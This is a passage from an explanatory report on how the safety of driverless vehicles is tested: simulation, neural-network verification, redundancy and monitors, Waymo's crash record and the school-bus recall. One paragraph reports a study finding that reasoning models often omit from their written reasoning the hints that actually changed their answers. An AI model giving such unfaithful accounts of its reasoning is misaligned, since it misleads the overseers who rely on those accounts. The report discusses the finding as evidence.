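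These tests use real steering, braking and computer timing instead of simulated versions. They do not check the traffic model, because the virtual drivers are the same in both settings. Liu and colleagues' laps did not check perception either, because the software again received the objects' positions directly.

Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla with its own cameras, using a dummy car and a dummy child on low robotic platforms that a vehicle can safely drive over. The Tesla passed five tests with a car turning left across its path and five with a child crossing away from a crosswalk. Autoware had collided in 56% and 79% of the corresponding simulated cases. The comparison can't show whether the simulator was too harsh, because the two vehicles ran different software. Ten passes are also weak evidence, because they would be compatible with a failure rate of 26% even if the cases had been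 a random sample.

A more informative design is to run the same version of the same vehicle through matching real and simulated scenes. The paired results can then correct an estimate from a larger simulation, using a difference estimator, as survey statisticians call it. Suppose the manufacturer recreates 500 street scenes in the simulator. The shuttle has a near-miss in 17 of the real scenes and 12 of the simulated ones, including 10 scenes where it has one in both versions. The simulator therefore underestimates the near-miss rate by 5 in 500, or 1 percentage point. If a further 50,000 simulated scenes give a rate of 2.25%, the corrected estimate is 3.25%.

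The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.60 points, compared with 0.81 for the 500 street scenes alone. This gain is equivalent to testing about 80% more scenes on the street, but it depends on near-misses occurring in mostly the same scenes in simulation as on the street. If none of the 12 simulated near-misses had matched a real one, the standard error would have been 1.08 points, worse than ignoring the simulator. For injuries, the simulated and street results would almost certainly agree in all 500 pairs, so the correction would be zero whatever the simulator's true bias was.

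Zhao and colleagues suggest another way to combine the two kinds of data, which is to apply the methods for comparing an old software version with a new one, using the simulator in place of the old version. This would require a justified degree of confidence that the vehicle fails no more often on the road than in the simulator. As with a software update, a long record without failures in the simulator would reduce the real driving required only if that confidence were very high. The manufacturer could run the simulated trips in days but would still have to justify the confidence, and Zhao and colleagues leave the model for doing so to future work.

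## Proof, inspection and redundancy

Statistical and simulated tests cover only the inputs and outputs of the shuttle's software, and a learned network contains no readable braking rule from which engineers could predict its behaviour in untested situations. Engineers can instead try to prove properties of the network mathematically, inspect it for the reasons behind its outputs, or design the vehicle so that its safety doesn't depend on understanding the network.

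### Proving a property of a network

To verify a neural network formally, engineers specify an input region and a property that the output must have throughout that region. A program called a verifier then searches the region for a counterexample, an input that breaks the property. Unless it runs out of time, it returns either a counterexample or a proof that none exists. A proof covers every input in the region, including those that nobody tested.

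Many of these networks consist of ReLU units, each of which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a tiny network with two such units controls the shuttle's speed as it creeps towards its garage wall. If x is the distance to the wall in metres, the speed in metres per second is

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

The engineers want a proof that the speed never exceeds 1.5 at any distance from 0 to 2 metres. A simple verifier first bounds each unit separately. The first unit is at most 2 and the second is at least 0, so y is at most 2. This bound is too loose to prove the limit, because the two extremes can't occur at the same distance. The verifier then splits the range at 1 metre. Below that point the second unit is zero, so y equals x and is at most 1. Above it both units are active, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1, and the speed stays below 1.5 over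 the whole range.

Splitting works because the network becomes a linear formula once the verifier fixes each unit as on or off. But n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Practical verifiers therefore compute bounds that rule out many combinations at once, and split only where the bounds are too loose.

The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its original design looked up the best manoeuvre in a table of more than two gigabytes, which researchers compressed into 45 small networks with 300 ReLU units each. Each network takes five numbers describing the distance, direction and speeds of the two aircraft, and scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked ten properties. It proved that none of the 42 networks tested for one property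 would advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. For another property, concerning which instructions may follow a weak left turn, it found a counterexample.

Directed testing can beat random trips only if it rests on the belief that the shuttle injures nobody outside its rarest class of situations. A proof would justify that belief, but the ACAS Xu proofs are much narrower. They concern only the instruction the network selects when its five inputs are correct. They don't establish that the sensors measured those inputs correctly or that the two aircraft will miss each other.

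### What verifiers attempt now

Developers of verifiers compare them in an annual competition. The organisers' report *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes many of the tasks, most of which returned in 2026. The table gives the number of task instances from the 2026 report, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Each instance combines a network, an input region, a property and a time limit.

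| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property to prove or refute | Instances in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone flight controller | 275 | 6 | The controller keeps the drone stable within a region | 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Limits on the instruction given | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The label stays the same after tiny pixel changes | 200 |
| Aircraft taxiing by camera | 203,000 | 4 | The output stays close to that of a simple linear model | 60 |
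| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | The label stays the same after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 |

These sizes describe the tasks that the organisers set, and a verifier that runs out of time on an instance has proved nothing about it. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty, because the region to be searched depends on how much of the input can change. That region is small if only one pixel of an image can change, even for a huge network, but it has 150,528 dimensions if every pixel can.

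The transformers are a better indication of where the difficulty lies. A transformer is the type of network behind most current language models and many vision systems. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the team that proposed this benchmark made its transformers shallow and narrow because larger ones are so hard to verify. The benchmark's transformers have two or three layers and classify 32-by-32-pixel images into ten categories with about 60% accuracy. The team also discarded images for which it could easily find a counterexample or a proof, so a verifier's score on the remaining images doesn't estimate how often the network is robust on images in general. Both reports still call neural-network verification an open problem.

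A proof is also only as trustworthy as the program that produced it. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. The organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance, so they rely on verifiers disagreeing, and a verifier that claims a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. If a faulty verifier reports a proof and no competitor finds a counterexample, the error can go unnoticed. The tool vibecheck, which came second of 13 in 2026, was largely the work of an AI coding agent that its developers directed over two months. Another entrant, SobolBox, sometimes reports that a property holds on the basis of sampling and optimisation alone, and its developer calls those results "high-confidence but unsound".

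Rounding causes a subtler problem, because many verifiers model networks with exact real numbers while computers run them with finite precision. In earlier rounds, the organisers allowed counterexamples to miss the specification by a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. In 2026 they required the input to satisfy the specification exactly and recomputed the output on a fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline results can still depend on the computer. A proof about the shuttle's network on a workstation therefore doesn't automatically apply to the chip in the vehicle, which may round differently.

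### Why perception resists proof

ACAS Xu suits formal proof because its inputs are physical quantities, so engineers can express "close and straight ahead" as ranges of numbers. The shuttle's camera software takes in millions of pixel values. Nobody can prove that it detects every pedestrian, because nobody can define the set of all images that contain one, including images of people in costumes, people carrying ladders and people with only their legs visible behind a van.

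Verifiers therefore check a substitute called robustness. They take an image with a known label and prove that the network's output stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. In the transformer benchmark, that amount is 1/255 of the brightness range, or one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Since each of the image's 3,072 values can stay the same or move one step up or down, a single proof can cover about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ digital images, more than any test programme could run.

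Even so, the proof covers very little of what happens on a street. At 18 km/h the shuttle moves half a metre in a tenth of a second. By then the edges of nearby objects have shifted in the image, and many pixels have changed by far more than one step. The next frame from the same camera therefore usually falls outside the proven region. Proofs for ten thousand sampled images would cover only a small region around each one, leaving the images between them unproven.

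Robustness also differs from correctness, so a proof that a network's label is robust is useful only if the label is right. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that outputs "dog" for every image, which is perfectly robust but useless. A network that mistakes a person with a ladder for a lamp post can be just as robust around that image.

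One way to get a usable specification is to place an image generator in front of the network. The taxiing benchmark does this for a controller that steers an aircraft by camera. The generator draws the view of the taxiway from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two that represent variation in the surroundings. The verifier treats the generator and controller as a single network with four inputs, so engineers can state the property in terms of position and heading. The proof covers only views that the generator can draw, which is another form of simulation bias. If the generator never draws a puddle that reflects the sky, for example, the proof doesn't cover how the controller responds to one.

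### Proof combined with statistics

Dong and colleagues try to derive a failure probability from robustness. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells and add up the cells' misclassification rates, each weighted by the cell's share of the operational profile. An assessor does the same with scenario classes, but these cells are so small that all the inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. Dong and colleagues justify this by observing that, in image datasets, pictures of different kinds of object are usually much further apart, pixel by pixel, than the distances used in robustness studies.

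Each cell of the input space has a weight, estimated by smoothing the recorded operational data into a continuous distribution, and a misclassification rate, estimated by testing the network on random inputs from the cell. A formal proof can replace some of this testing. If a verifier shows that the network is correct on 60% of a cell's volume, and inputs are spread evenly over the cell, the chance of failure on an input from that cell is at most 40%.

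In their first example, a network sorts points in a square into two classes. They divided the square into 62,500 cells and estimated a failure probability of 0.49%. On test data, the network misclassified 1.8% of the points, nearly four times the estimate. In a second example, with sparser training data, the estimate was 0.83% and the test error was 8.0%. If the test points came from the operational profile, the estimate and the test error should measure the same thing, and the difference would have to be due to chance.

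Part of the reason may be how the method handles cells that contain no labelled data. It takes a majority vote of the network's own outputs in the cell and treats the winner as correct. If the shuttle's network labels everything in one such cell "lamp post" when the object is a person with a ladder, the method accepts "lamp post" as correct and counts the cell as free of failures. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs another way to detect regions where the network performs very badly, such as paying people to label more images.

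The reported uncertainty also looks too small. The upper confidence bound in the first example is 0.004899, barely above the estimate. The method's formula adds about two standard deviations to the estimate, which gives about 0.0088 with the published variance of 0.000004. The published bound would be right only if the figure listed as the variance were the standard deviation.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so for realistic images the method can examine only a sample of the cells. For an underwater robot, Dong and colleagues compressed each camera image from 196,608 values to eight before estimating the operational profile. The method relies on seven assumptions. Dong and colleagues call one of these, that the estimates for different cells are independent, "hard to justify in practice".

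A trial with a wheeled robot that recognised traffic signs shows why proof of robustness alone can mislead. Dong and colleagues trained one version of the robot's network normally and another to resist small pixel changes. The second method cut the network's average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, from 0.98 to about 0.81. They concluded that such training can make a network less reliable overall if it reduces accuracy too much. A manufacturer that optimised the shuttle for robustness proofs could make it more dangerous for the same reason.

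#### From perception errors to a safe journey

A misclassification doesn't always cause harm, because the vehicle may classify the object correctly a moment later. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) therefore models the whole loop of sensing, steering and movement. It divides the vehicle's possible positions into tiles and records how often the perception software makes each size of error in each tile. Since these records are only a sample, the paper replaces each error frequency with a confidence interval.

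The result is an interval Markov decision process, a model in which each state leads to several possible next states, with each probability known only to within a range. A program then calculates the vehicle's chance of reaching its goal safely under the least favourable combination of probabilities within those ranges. With a stated confidence based on the sample, the true chance is at least that high.

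In a simulated task, an agent had to reach a point on a small map without hitting the walls. With 95% confidence in the sample, its guaranteed minimum chance of success ranged from 69% at the most distant starting point to 84% at the nearest. The agent always succeeded in separate runs under unchanged conditions, so the guarantee was very cautious, partly because of the size of the tiles. In another comparison, halving the tiles' width raised the guaranteed minimum from 3.6% to 99.98%.

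In the second task, a network estimated a toy car's position from noisy pictures as the car tried to climb a hill. Peper and colleagues report a guaranteed minimum of 99.91% for two starting states. In both, the car was already moving fast and about four steps from the goal.

That still permits 900 failures per million runs, and the shuttle's target would be much harder to reach. In the first task, Peper and colleagues collected 200 readings per tile. If a gross misreading occurs once in 1,000 readings, there is an 82% chance that 200 readings contain none. Their published procedure computes intervals only for readings that appear in the data, so the model does not appear to account for a misreading that is absent from them. Even with an interval for unseen errors, 200 readings without a gross misreading would not rule out a rate of 1.5% in each tile.

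The other half of the method checks whether the guarantee still applies in a new environment. Peper and colleagues collect new data, update a probability distribution over the error rates, and calculate the chance that the true rates lie within the old intervals. When the environment was the same, this chance was between 65% and 78%. When they biased the position estimates strongly enough to cut the success rate to between 2.5% and 51%, it fell to zero in all ten cases. They excluded smaller shifts because they could not determine whether these lay outside the model, so the experiment doesn't show that the check would detect a change that made the agent fail on one run in twenty.

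The confidence figure is also the median over all tiles, whereas the guarantee holds only if every tile fits. If each of the 576 tiles in the first task had an independent 70% chance of fitting, the chance that all of them fitted would be about 10⁻⁸⁹. Peper and colleagues chose the median because the worst tile often has too little data to be informative. The figure is useful for detecting large changes, but the shuttle's manufacturer couldn't use it as the probability that the safety guarantee holds on a new route.

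### Explanations as evidence

Engineers can try to find out why a network did something instead of proving what it will do. A common tool is the saliency map, which shows the parts of an image that most influenced the output. If the maps for the shuttle's test-track stops highlight the dummy's yellow frame, the developers have found a serious fault that 50 successful stops did not reveal.

A map that highlights the dummy itself is harder to interpret, because it may not reflect how the network works. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer. A faithful map should change completely, since the network no longer recognises anything. Maps from some popular methods hardly changed when the upper layers became random,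 because they mostly traced the edges in the picture. People find such maps convincing because the edges usually outline the object.

Written explanations have a similar weakness. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested language models that write out their reasoning by adding hints about the answer to the questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may do better or worse, but a fluent account of the reasoning is not sufficient evidence of what produced the answer.

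Even perfectly faithful explanations wouldn't bound a failure rate, because each one covers a single input. Suppose engineers inspect 300 randomly chosen stops and find that the shuttle reacted to the person every time. By the failure-free bound, it could still react to something else in 1% of cases. It could also react to the right thing and misjudge the distance. To generalise further, the engineers would need to know that the same mechanism operates on every relevant input, which they found too hard to prove.

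Explanations are more useful for suggesting tests. If a map implies that the shuttle relies on the frame, testers can remove the frame, or put it in an empty road, and see how the shuttle responds. The result is evidence about the shuttle's behaviour even if the map was not faithful.

A manufacturer could avoid the problem by using a model that people can read. Delseny and colleagues note that linear models are easy to interpret and have good mathematical properties, but perform poorly on complex problems with many inputs. They are suitable for judging brake wear from a few temperature readings, but not for finding a child in a camera image.

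### Two channels and shared failures

Aircraft designers have long used redundancy, where several components do the same job so that the aircraft stays safe if one fails. A driverless shuttle might have a camera channel and a channel for lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Each channel would have its own software, and the shuttle would brake if either detected somebody. If each channel misses one person in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both miss the same person once in a million encounters.

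The calculation changes if some situations are hard for both channels. Suppose all failures occur in the hardest 1% of encounters, where each channel misses one person in ten. Each channel still misses one in 1,000 overall, but both miss the same person in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all encounters, or one in 10,000. That is 100 times the rate expected if failures were independent, even though neither channel influences the other.

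More generally, if θ₁(s) and θ₂(s) are the channels' chances of failing in situation s, then

chance that both fail = average of θ₁(s) × θ₂(s) = p₁p₂ + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

The covariance is positive when the same situations tend to be difficult for both channels. It can also be negative, for example when low sun makes only the camera fail, dense spray makes only the lidar fail, and these conditions never occur together, so the channels never both fail. The channels should therefore have different weaknesses, which separate development teams alone don't guarantee.

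*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases. Individual versions were quite reliable, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as independence would predict, and eight versions failed together on two of those cases.

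Adding a second version still reduced failures more than fiftyfold. From the published counts, an average version failed about 700 times in the million cases, while an average pair failed together about 13 times. Multiplying the individual failure rates, which assumes independence, would have predicted about 0.4 joint failures, an underestimate by a factor of more than 30.

Learned systems can also fail together because developers often train them on similar data. *Beyond Accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared the errors of many image-recognition networks, picture by picture. The networks made far more of the same errors than chance would explain, even when their designs differed. Their errors overlapped much less with people's errors. Using two camera networks from different suppliers may therefore add less safety than their different designs suggest. A camera and a lidar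 measure different things, so the finding doesn't apply directly to them, but they can still share a cause of failure, such as fog, a muddy windscreen in front of both sensors, or a training set without wheelchairs.

The manufacturer can't confirm that the two channels fail independently just by comparing their records. When only one channel detects a person, the disagreement reveals the error, but when both miss the person, both records show an empty road. Finding those joint failures takes a third source, such as people who review the video. Showing that both channels miss a person less than once in a million encounters takes about 3 million reviewed encounters without a joint failure, the same number needed for a single system whose internal workings can't be inspected.

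### Simple monitors

A redundant channel can do less than the system it backs up. A runtime monitor, for example, can leave the driving to the learned system and intervene only when a collision seems imminent. It doesn't have to distinguish between pedestrians, bicycles and bins, so engineers can often write it as a short conventional program.

Suppose the shuttle's monitor uses lidar to measure the distance to the nearest solid object in its path. At 18 km/h, or 5 metres per second, the shuttle travels 1.5 metres during a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. Braking at 3 metres per second squared takes another 5²/(2 × 3), or about 4.2 metres. If the monitor brakes whenever an object comes within 7.7 metres, the shuttle stops about two metres short of a stationary object. Engineers can prove this for every speed and distance because the rule is a formula they wrote. The proof doesn't depend on the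 learned software, so updates to that software don't invalidate it.

The proof depends on physical assumptions. If a pedestrian steps out 5 metres ahead, the shuttle covers 1.5 metres before it starts to brake and reaches the pedestrian at about 7 km/h. The monitor has followed its rule, and only a lower speed limit near parked vans would prevent the collision. On ice the brakes wouldn't achieve the assumed deceleration, which is one reason to exclude ice from the operational design domain.

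The Uber crash in Tempe shows what a separate monitor might achieve. The test car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever its automated driving software was in control, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with the factory system active. The car avoided the collision in 17 and slowed to less than 16 km/h before impact in the other three. Although Volvo ran these simulations itself, they suggest that a simpler system could have prevented Elaine Herzberg's death without classifying her correctly.

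A monitor with a simple rule still needs accurate information about its surroundings. If the lidar receives no reflection from a dark, wet coat, the proven rule calculates the stopping distance to whatever is behind the person wearing it. If the monitor takes its list of objects from the main system's perception software, it misses every pedestrian that software misses. If it uses a second neural network to find people, the engineers again have to validate an opaque component.

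The relevant measure of a safety monitor is how many of the main system's errors it catches, not its average reliability. Suppose the main system makes a dangerous error on one trip in 10,000, and each uncaught error causes an injury. To limit injuries to one per million trips, the monitor has to catch 99 of every 100 such errors, including those caused by fog or glare. A monitor that detects 99.9% of objects in ordinary traffic may still miss one in ten of the objects that the main system misses. Evidence about simple safety subsystems can justify some of an assessor's prior confidence, but only if it covers the conditions that are difficult for both systems.

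A more sensitive monitor also brakes needlessly more often. Spray, exhaust fumes or a drifting plastic bag can appear as solid obstacles in lidar data, and a hard stop can throw a standing passenger to the floor. If the monitor brakes needlessly on one trip in 10,000, and one in 100 of those stops injures somebody, false alarms alone cause one injury per million trips, which is all that the shuttle's target allows. Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring several consecutive lidar readings before the shuttle brakes, but with each extra tenth of a second the shuttle travels another half metre towards any real obstacle.

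## Crash records and recalls of robotaxi fleets

Once a fleet carries passengers without a driver, its operator can calculate a crash rate by dividing crashes by miles driven, without having to estimate the operational profile or simulate pedestrians. Comparing that rate with the rate for human drivers is harder, because their crashes are recorded in different databases under different rules. Crash counts also miss dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash.

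### Waymo's record and its human benchmark

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety page, Waymo compares its crashes with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts in the table are calculated from the rates and differences Waymo publishes.

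| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Waymo, per million miles | Human, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

A million trips round the shuttle's three-kilometre loop would result in about 1.25 injury crashes at Waymo's rate. The shuttle's target of one injury per million trips is therefore close to what a real fleet achieves, although Waymo's cars drive faster and its crash count excludes passengers hurt by a hard stop without a collision.

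Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police records and official mileage for the counties where it operates, keeping only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A fleet's crash rate covers only its own vehicles and their miles, so the human rate has to be calculated per vehicle too. Across the United States in 2022 there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so using the first rate would make human drivers look much safer than they are.

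Next, Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers crash six times per million miles in a city's centre and twice in its suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre. Their citywide rate is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 70% of its driving in the centre would crash 4.8 times per million miles if it drove as safely as the human drivers. Waymo can't make a similar adjustment for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages, although crashes are more frequent late at night.

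Waymo raises its injury benchmark to account for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo divides the reported rate by 0.68. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and Waymo's reduction about 74%. Waymo does not correct its benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries.

The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, and cars of all ages. Newer cars have better safety features, which could account for some of the difference. Waymo cites a study it conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re of insurance claims from 25 million miles of driving. Bodily injury claims were 92% less frequent for Waymo's vehicles than for human-driven vehicles in general and 90% less frequent than for recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

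### The insurance institute's count

In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) accounted for unreported crashes by removing the robotaxi crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported, instead of estimating how many human crashes were missing from police records. They work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers.

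The researchers began with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Many were duplicates, and others described manual driving, private property or events that weren't crashes, such as a parking gate touching a car. Removing these left 736 usable cases. The researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police if the car had no expensive sensors and didn't carry a well-known company's name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 cases, of which 64 involved a driverless Waymo.

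Those cars had driven 50.0 million miles, which gives 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas, again excluding freeways, had 4.06. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%.

That interval accounts for chance but not for uncertainty in the researchers' judgements about each case. They classed 25 of the 64 crashes as "yes" and 39 as "maybe". Counting only the "yes" cases would put Waymo's crash rate 88% below the human rate. Adding the 308 driverless Waymo cases they rejected to the 64 would put it 83% above, although this would compare every trivial contact with only the human crashes serious enough to report.

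Teoh and colleagues checked their coding against signs of police involvement in the files. These appeared in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rejected ones, and the team concluded that they had probably counted too many crashes rather than too few. But these percentages imply police involvement in about 180 cases, more than the 159 they counted. This doesn't prove an undercount either, because officers may take an interest in a minor scrape just because the car has no driver.

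Austin was the exception in the study, with a Waymo crash rate about 3% above the human rate. That figure is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles, so the true rate could be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21.1 million miles in Austin and reported 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark there.

The two human benchmarks differ most in San Francisco. Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, or about 4.6 before the correction for unreported crashes, while Teoh and colleagues used 1.27. Their benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo drove mostly within San Francisco itself, and its benchmark gives extra weight to the places where it drives most. This may be why Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, compared with 76% fewer in Phoenix.

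Waymo's injury crash rate is 55% lower than the human rate even in a comparison deliberately tilted against Waymo. Its 0.67 injury crashes per million miles include minor alleged injuries, while Teoh and colleagues' overall human rate of 1.49 excludes crashes that people didn't report. The disputes about method affect the size of the advantage but seem unlikely to remove it.

Robotaxis have a lower injury rate partly because they sometimes travel empty, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one occupant. The robotaxi was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes. Of those 31, 81% damaged only property, compared with 55% of the crashes in which it was occupied. Airbags are a useful check because they deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and Waymo reports the same 82% reduction in deployments.

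Waymo's advantage over human drivers is smaller for rear-end collisions than for other kinds of crash. Its 183 injury crashes include 88 rear-end collisions, compared with 169 expected for human drivers. In Teoh and colleagues' smaller sample, another vehicle ran into the Waymo in 13 of the 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes. A robotaxi that brakes hard for shadows would also be hit from behind, even if it never hit anyone, which is a good reason to count crashes regardless of fault.

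Teoh and colleagues made their judgements independently of the industry, but their data came from Waymo, which filed the crash reports and supplied the mileage. No other robotaxi company publishes enough mileage for a similar comparison.

### What 271 million miles can support

The record is long enough to measure the rate of injury crashes as well as bound it. With 183 such crashes, the margin of error is about 14%, so the rate over these miles was probably between 0.58 and 0.78 per million. The margin is much wider for serious injuries, but three crashes are so far below the expected 58 that chance can't plausibly explain the difference.

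Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles for deaths assumes that nobody dies. Waymo's total is close to that figure, but Waymo doesn't report deaths separately from serious injuries, so up to three of its three crashes with serious injury or death may have been fatal. If none were, the 95% upper bound would be 1.10 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, just above the human figure of 1.09 deaths that Kalra and Paddock used. The bound would be 1.75 with one fatal crash and 2.86 with three.

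The human figure also needs adjusting because it covers all American roads and counts people killed instead of vehicles involved. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers on non-freeway roads in the robotaxi cities were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about six over 271.3 million miles. A robotaxi record over that distance would be statistically significantly better only if it had at most one fatal crash. Even this benchmark is probably too high for Waymo, because a fifth of the human crashes happened on roads with limits above 45 mph, where its cars had none. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

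The calculation also combines all software versions. Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo's cars had driven over 220 million miles through March 2026, so they drove roughly 50 million in the following three months. If a new version had doubled the injury rate during those months, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 79%. Waymo acknowledges that it pools versions because dividing the miles would weaken the statistics. It uses a separate safety case to decide whether each release is fit for use.

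Individual software versions have driven far fewer miles than the fleet as a whole. One Waymo release from August 2025 ran on most of the fleet for about eight weeks, at roughly 2 million miles a week. If there were no deaths in those 16 million miles, the upper bound on the release's death rate would be about 17 times the human rate. At Waymo's average rate, there would be about 11 injury crashes over that distance, enough to detect a release that was several times worse but not one that was 30% worse.

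Waymo also reports results by city, with Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles accounting for 89% of the miles. In Atlanta, where it has driven 8.6 million miles, it reports a 100% reduction in serious injuries. Human drivers would have about two serious-injury crashes over that distance on average, so a fleet that was only as safe as they are would have a 15% chance of having none.

Waymo's error bars also depend on the assumption that crashes occur independently. This assumption is weaker for robotaxis than for human drivers, because thousands of robotaxis run the same software and can acquire the same fault within days.

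### Miles with a person at the wheel

Tesla's unsupervised record is much shorter. Electrek put it at about 380,000 miles in July 2026. Human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' study would have had one or two police-reported crashes over that distance, so even a record with no crashes would have been weak evidence of safety.

Most driving with Tesla's software is supervised by a person, so crash rates from those miles measure the safety of the software and the driver together. For example, if the software alone would cause ten crashes per million miles and supervising drivers prevented 95% of them, the pair would have 0.5 crashes per million miles, one-eighth the rate of Teoh and colleagues' human drivers. Without supervision, the same software would crash more than twice as often as those drivers.

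If drivers switch the software on for easy roads and take over in bad weather or at awkward junctions, its miles will contain fewer hazards than ordinary driving. More supervised miles would make the estimate for driver and software together more precise, but would not separate the software's contribution from the driver's. To separate them, the manufacturer would need to know what would have happened if the driver had not intervened each time, and not knowing this also makes falling disengagement rates unreliable.

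### The school-bus recall

American law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for such buses.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to a release of 20 August 2025 that changed how its software predicted what other road users intended to do. Waymo's cars had long had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and these had not caused the fault until the release changed another part of the software. After the release, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and move the car to clear the road. A regression test that ended as soon as the car stopped would have missed the fault.

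The dates below come from that filing, from NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), from the recall query NHTSA opened a year later, and from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The August release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September 2025 | Waymo's monitoring picks up the first known case |
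| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens an investigation after media reports |
| 5–17 November 2025 | Waymo installs a fix on all affected cars |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo passes a stopped bus in Austin after a remote worker's error |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

Waymo had already updated the cars' software over the air when it filed the recall, and the filing made that update a formal remedy for a safety defect. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed its cars now handled such situations better than human drivers.

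School districts kept finding Waymo vehicles illegally passing stopped school buses. Austin's district said that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) put the number of violations there at 24 by mid-January.

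NHTSA then found that most of the incidents it had identified in its first investigation happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said it had fixed every car. The agency did not say how many incidents there were. It opened the new query to assess the fix and find out what caused the later incidents, and has not concluded that the fix failed. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that the query covers 2,895 vehicles. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026.

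The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about eight weeks. The following year had perhaps 36 school weeks, and Waymo's weekly mileage roughly doubled over that year. The cars may have driven about seven times as far during school weeks after the fix as they had with the fault. If 60% of the incidents came after the fix, the rate per mile could still have fallen by almost 80%. Publicity may also have made schools more likely to report incidents.

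Waymo's reply has a similar weakness, because a violation leads to a citation only if somebody notices and reports it. The first known case led to no citation. Even so, Austin alone had recorded more than one citation a week in the autumn of 2025. If its officials remained as watchful and Waymo's cars met as many buses, several months of school without a citation would be strong evidence of improvement. Changes made after the November update might explain that improvement, since violations continued for months after the update.

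### Other causes of the same violation

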